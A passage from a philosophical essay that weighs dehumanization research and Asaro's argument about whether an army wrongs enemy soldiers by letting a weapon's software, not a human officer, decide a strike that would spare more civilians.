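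The gunner doesn't fit neatly into either category. Rai and colleagues grouped enemy soldiers with murderers, on the theory that people want to harm both because they deserve it. But an officer who kills a blameless conscript only to stop his shells is harming him for a further purpose, so recognizing him might hold her back. The civilians are a clearer case of harm for a further purpose, since the officer accepts their deaths to achieve something else. The correlation for Iraqi civilians suggests that people who see bystanders as human may be less willing to accept such deaths, though it comes from only about fifty people and doesn't show causation. But if recognition does save innocent lives, it may do so mainly when people think about those near the target, while the relational view is mostly about the target himself.

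Other studies don't all agree. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. Both groups dehumanized each other to a similarly extreme degree, and people who dehumanized the other side more were also more hostile, even after controlling for political ideology. These findings may be compatible with the view of Rai and colleagues, who argue that measures comparing people to animals may reflect dislike or a wish to degrade someone as well as a failure to see a mind.

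A study of criminal punishment is harder to reconcile with their results. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that people who dehumanized offenders recommended harsher punishments, independently of how outraged they felt. Yet punishing offenders is a standard case of harming people who seem to deserve it. The title of a later study suggests another explanation, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. People may punish someone harshly because they think he has a bad character, without seeing him as less human.

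Researchers know even less about mass killing. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes a "dearth of empirical evidence" linking dehumanization to mass killing. Relying on recognition to prevent a massacre would therefore be unwise.

### Restraint and what the army owes

These experiments measured only something like seeing the victim as a person. The recognition that the relational view requires also includes attending to whether an attack is permissible. Rodger may have seen that his victims had minds, but he didn't care whether he was allowed to kill them.

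So defenders could say that full recognition restrains people even if merely seeing a mind does not. That is probably true, but almost by definition, because someone who attends properly to what she may do won't knowingly kill anyone she isn't permitted to kill. An army can't use it to predict how often tired and frightened soldiers will manage full recognition, and the planners' estimate of ten deaths is more useful for that.

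If recognition matters only because it leads to restraint, the army loses nothing by using a weapon that spares more people, just as a hospital loses nothing by using a monitor that counts a patient's pulse more accurately than a nurse. Asaro would say that the army does lose something, because it owed the forty soldiers a human decision whether or not that decision would have saved anyone. Similarly, a doctor owes a dying patient the truth even if it won't prolong his life.

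But a doctor can usually tell the truth without harming anyone else. If the planners are right, the army can give the soldiers a human decision only by killing a seventh civilian, and perhaps an eighth, ninth and tenth. These civilians never owed the soldiers anything, and it is hard to believe that the army should kill them to give the soldiers what it owes them. Defenders could accept this and still hold that the weapon wrongs the soldiers. The army would then have a reason to improve the software's advice and train its officers to use it, so that next time a human can decide without more civilians dying.
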